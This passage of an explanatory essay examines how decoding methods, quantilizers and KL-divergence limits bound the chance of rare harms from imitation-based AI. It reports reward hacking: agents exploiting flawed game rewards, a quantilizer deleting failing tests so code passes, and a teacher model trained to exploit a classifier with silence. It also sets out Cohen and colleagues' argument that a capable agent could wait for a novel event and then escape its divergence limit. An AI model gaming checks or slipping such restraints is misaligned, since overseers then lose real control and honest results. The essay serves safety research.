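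Both of these remedies could weaken the safety case. If a developer adds rewards so that a model keeps improving at its job, the model is no longer a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover it. The argument might still apply if better imitation could capture how people learn over months, but Byrnes doubts that it can. If Byrnes is right, a developer who relies on imitation alone gives up a major ability that competitors can pursue.

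### How much a decoder can multiply a rare harm

Even if a model imitates human text perfectly, a user may want better work than the average person produces. Any decoder that provides it has to change the model's probabilities, which may make a rare harm more common. The density ratio, q(x)/p(x), measures how many times more often the decoder produces output x than the original distribution does.

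Suppose that one in a million replies sampled at temperature 1 is a command that wipes a company's records. Best-of-N can't choose a reply that it never drew, so it returns this one with probability at most

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ N · p

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also uses the expression on the left, in a bound on best-of-N's divergence from the original model. With N = 100, the chance of the harmful reply is at most one in 10,000.

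That worst case requires the harmful reply to score higher than everything else. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact density ratio when no two replies tie:

density ratio = N · F^(N−1)

Here F is the share of samples that score no higher than the given reply. With N = 100, the ratio is 100 for the top-scoring reply, 37 for one at the 99th percentile and 0.003 for one at the 90th. Best-of-100 is therefore much safer than plain imitation if the harmful reply scores at or below the 90th percentile, but up to 100 times more dangerous if it scores near the top.

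If rewards stay within a fixed range, the reward-tilting formula also limits how much more likely any output can become, to a factor of exp(range/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which could raise the chance of the harmful reply to 2.2%.

Nucleus sampling can raise the probability of each token only slightly, but these increases multiply over the length of a text. At a threshold of 0.9, each token becomes at most 1.11 times as likely. A text of 100 tokens, all of which are kept, could become up to 38,000 times as likely, though the real figure is usually lower because the kept tokens often hold more than 90% of the probability.

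Power sampling has no limit that a developer can fix in advance. Its density ratio is

p(x)^(α−1) / Z

Z depends on how the model spreads its probability over the other replies. The table shows the chance of the harmful reply in two extreme cases.

| Safe replies | Temperature 1 | Power, α = 2 | Power, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply has nearly all the probability | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10²⁴ |
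| A billion replies share it equally | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

The second case could arise if the harmful reply is a short command and the safe ones are long explanations that the model can word in many ways. A base model trained to match the power distribution collapsed into very short answers for the same reason. If the harmful reply can also be worded in many ways, each as unlikely as any single safe reply, its total chance stays at one in a million. So the same exponent can almost eliminate a harm or make it almost certain, and a developer would need to know the whole distribution to predict which.

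### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method that limits optimization. It ranks the actions a person might take by some measure of usefulness, keeps the top fraction q of the human distribution, and chooses at random from those actions, in proportion to how likely a person is to take each one. At q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it always picks the most useful action that people ever take.

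Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The quantilizer either drops an action or divides its probability by q, except for an action at the cutoff, which gets something in between. If c(x) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, it follows that

average harm = Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ Σ [p(x)/q] · c(x) = (average human harm) / q

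If people's actions do $2 of hidden damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most $200 on average. If people's actions have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000, the same limit as for best-of-100. These limits hold however badly the designers define usefulness.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. If no action may become more than 100 times as likely, the best strategy is to make the most useful actions 100 times as likely.

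The condition that harm is never negative is important. Suppose half of human actions have hidden benefits worth $1,000 and the other half do $1,000 of hidden damage. People then do no damage on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could keep only the harmful half and do $1,000 of damage each time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, exact imitation still has a guarantee but quantilizers have none.

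Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot was meant to travel but earned rewards for leaning forward, and an agent trained on those rewards leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, an agent scored indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better on the real aim than the reward-maximising agents in all three games.

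Plain imitation was harder to beat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one with a theoretical guarantee. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, while these were approximations, and the pinball one had just 380 human games to learn from.

### Many actions and shared faults

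These limits apply to one decision at a time. A system that takes a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster with every action has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster in 10,000 actions. At the original risk of one in a million, reaching the same chance would take a million actions, which a popular AI service could perform quickly.

Some harms also need several steps. Suppose a disaster takes six, and people take each harmful step one time in ten, independently of the others. They complete all six one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could take the harmful step every time, if its measure of usefulness ranks that step first, and so always cause the disaster. Each step is then only 10 times as likely as it is for people, but the whole sequence is a million times as likely. A quantilizer with the same q that ranks complete six-step plans makes any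 plan at most 10 times as likely, so the risk of disaster is at most one in 100,000.

MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A comment on *Explained Simply* gives the example of a system that treats each day of stock trading as a separate decision even though the outcomes are correlated. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute it, but assumes that the costs are independent. A harm that occurs only after six particular steps appears to break that assumption.

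None of these limits helps prevent harm that people often do. Suppose one programmer in ten would delete a failing test to make a program look correct. An imitator would also delete the test 10% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks programs by the share of tests they pass could delete it every time without exceeding its limit. As with widely shared misconceptions, developers can remove the fault only by using a measure that detects it.

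### Staying close to an imperfect imitator

In practice, developers have to calculate these limits from a learned model, not from people's true probabilities. Suppose no person would ever send a reply that wipes the company's records, but the model gives that reply a one-in-a-million chance. The error adds about 0.0000014 bits to the average loss per reply, which is too little to notice. Yet best-of-100 sampling could produce the reply one time in 10,000.

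The usual penalty on a reward-trained model's KL divergence from the original model is a weaker restraint than a limit on the density ratio, because the divergence is an average of the log of that ratio. A formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of 3.6 nats on the divergence for best-of-100. A different decoder could have that same divergence and, 30% of the time, write a reply that has a one-in-a-million chance under the original model. With a divergence of 10 nats it could write that reply 76% of the time, and with 13.8 nats every time.

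Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent could exploit this. They analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of how people behave and gives shorter theories more weight. Any theory that fits the data has a variant in which people behave the same way until some event occurs, then do whatever earns the most reward. If that event has never happened, the data can't rule the variant out.

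If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write down, the variant keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original theory's weight, about one millionth. The agent can wait for the event and then act on the variant. The switch adds a penalty of about 13.9 nats, and there is almost no further penalty however long the agent continues. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

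No computer can run this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real model. They had Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, write a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained the teacher by rewarding it when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over 256 tokens.

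With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used much of this budget in the first few turns, because after several silent turns the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher also shifted toward empty replies, but less successfully. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

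A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within its divergence limit from the model but diverged from human behavior by more than that limit. A silent teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test whether an agent would find a dangerous plan as easily. But it did show that a small divergence per token can be misleading, because the teachers were silent at least as often in longer conversations, where the same total budget allowed less divergence per token.

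This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's case for pure imitation. A model sampled at temperature 1 would seldom become a silent teacher, whereas an agent that gains from silence looks for a way to become one.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible theories of human behaviour and gives each action its lowest probability under any of them. If the chance of wiping the records is one in a thousand under one theory, one in a million under another and zero under a third, the imitator uses zero. It assigns the leftover probability to asking a person for help. As long as the true theory is in the set, no action gets more probability than people would give it. Limiting an agent's divergence from this imitator then restrains the agent at least as well as limiting its divergence from people directly, and best-of-N sampling from the imitator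 makes no action more than N times as likely as it is for people.

No one yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for a language model. Developers could compare the predictions of several trained models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model might overlook the same possibility. In theory the imitator asks for help less often as it learns, but someone must still be available to answer. Cohen and colleagues expect an agent that stays close to such an imitator to be moderately better than people but less capable than an unrestricted agent.
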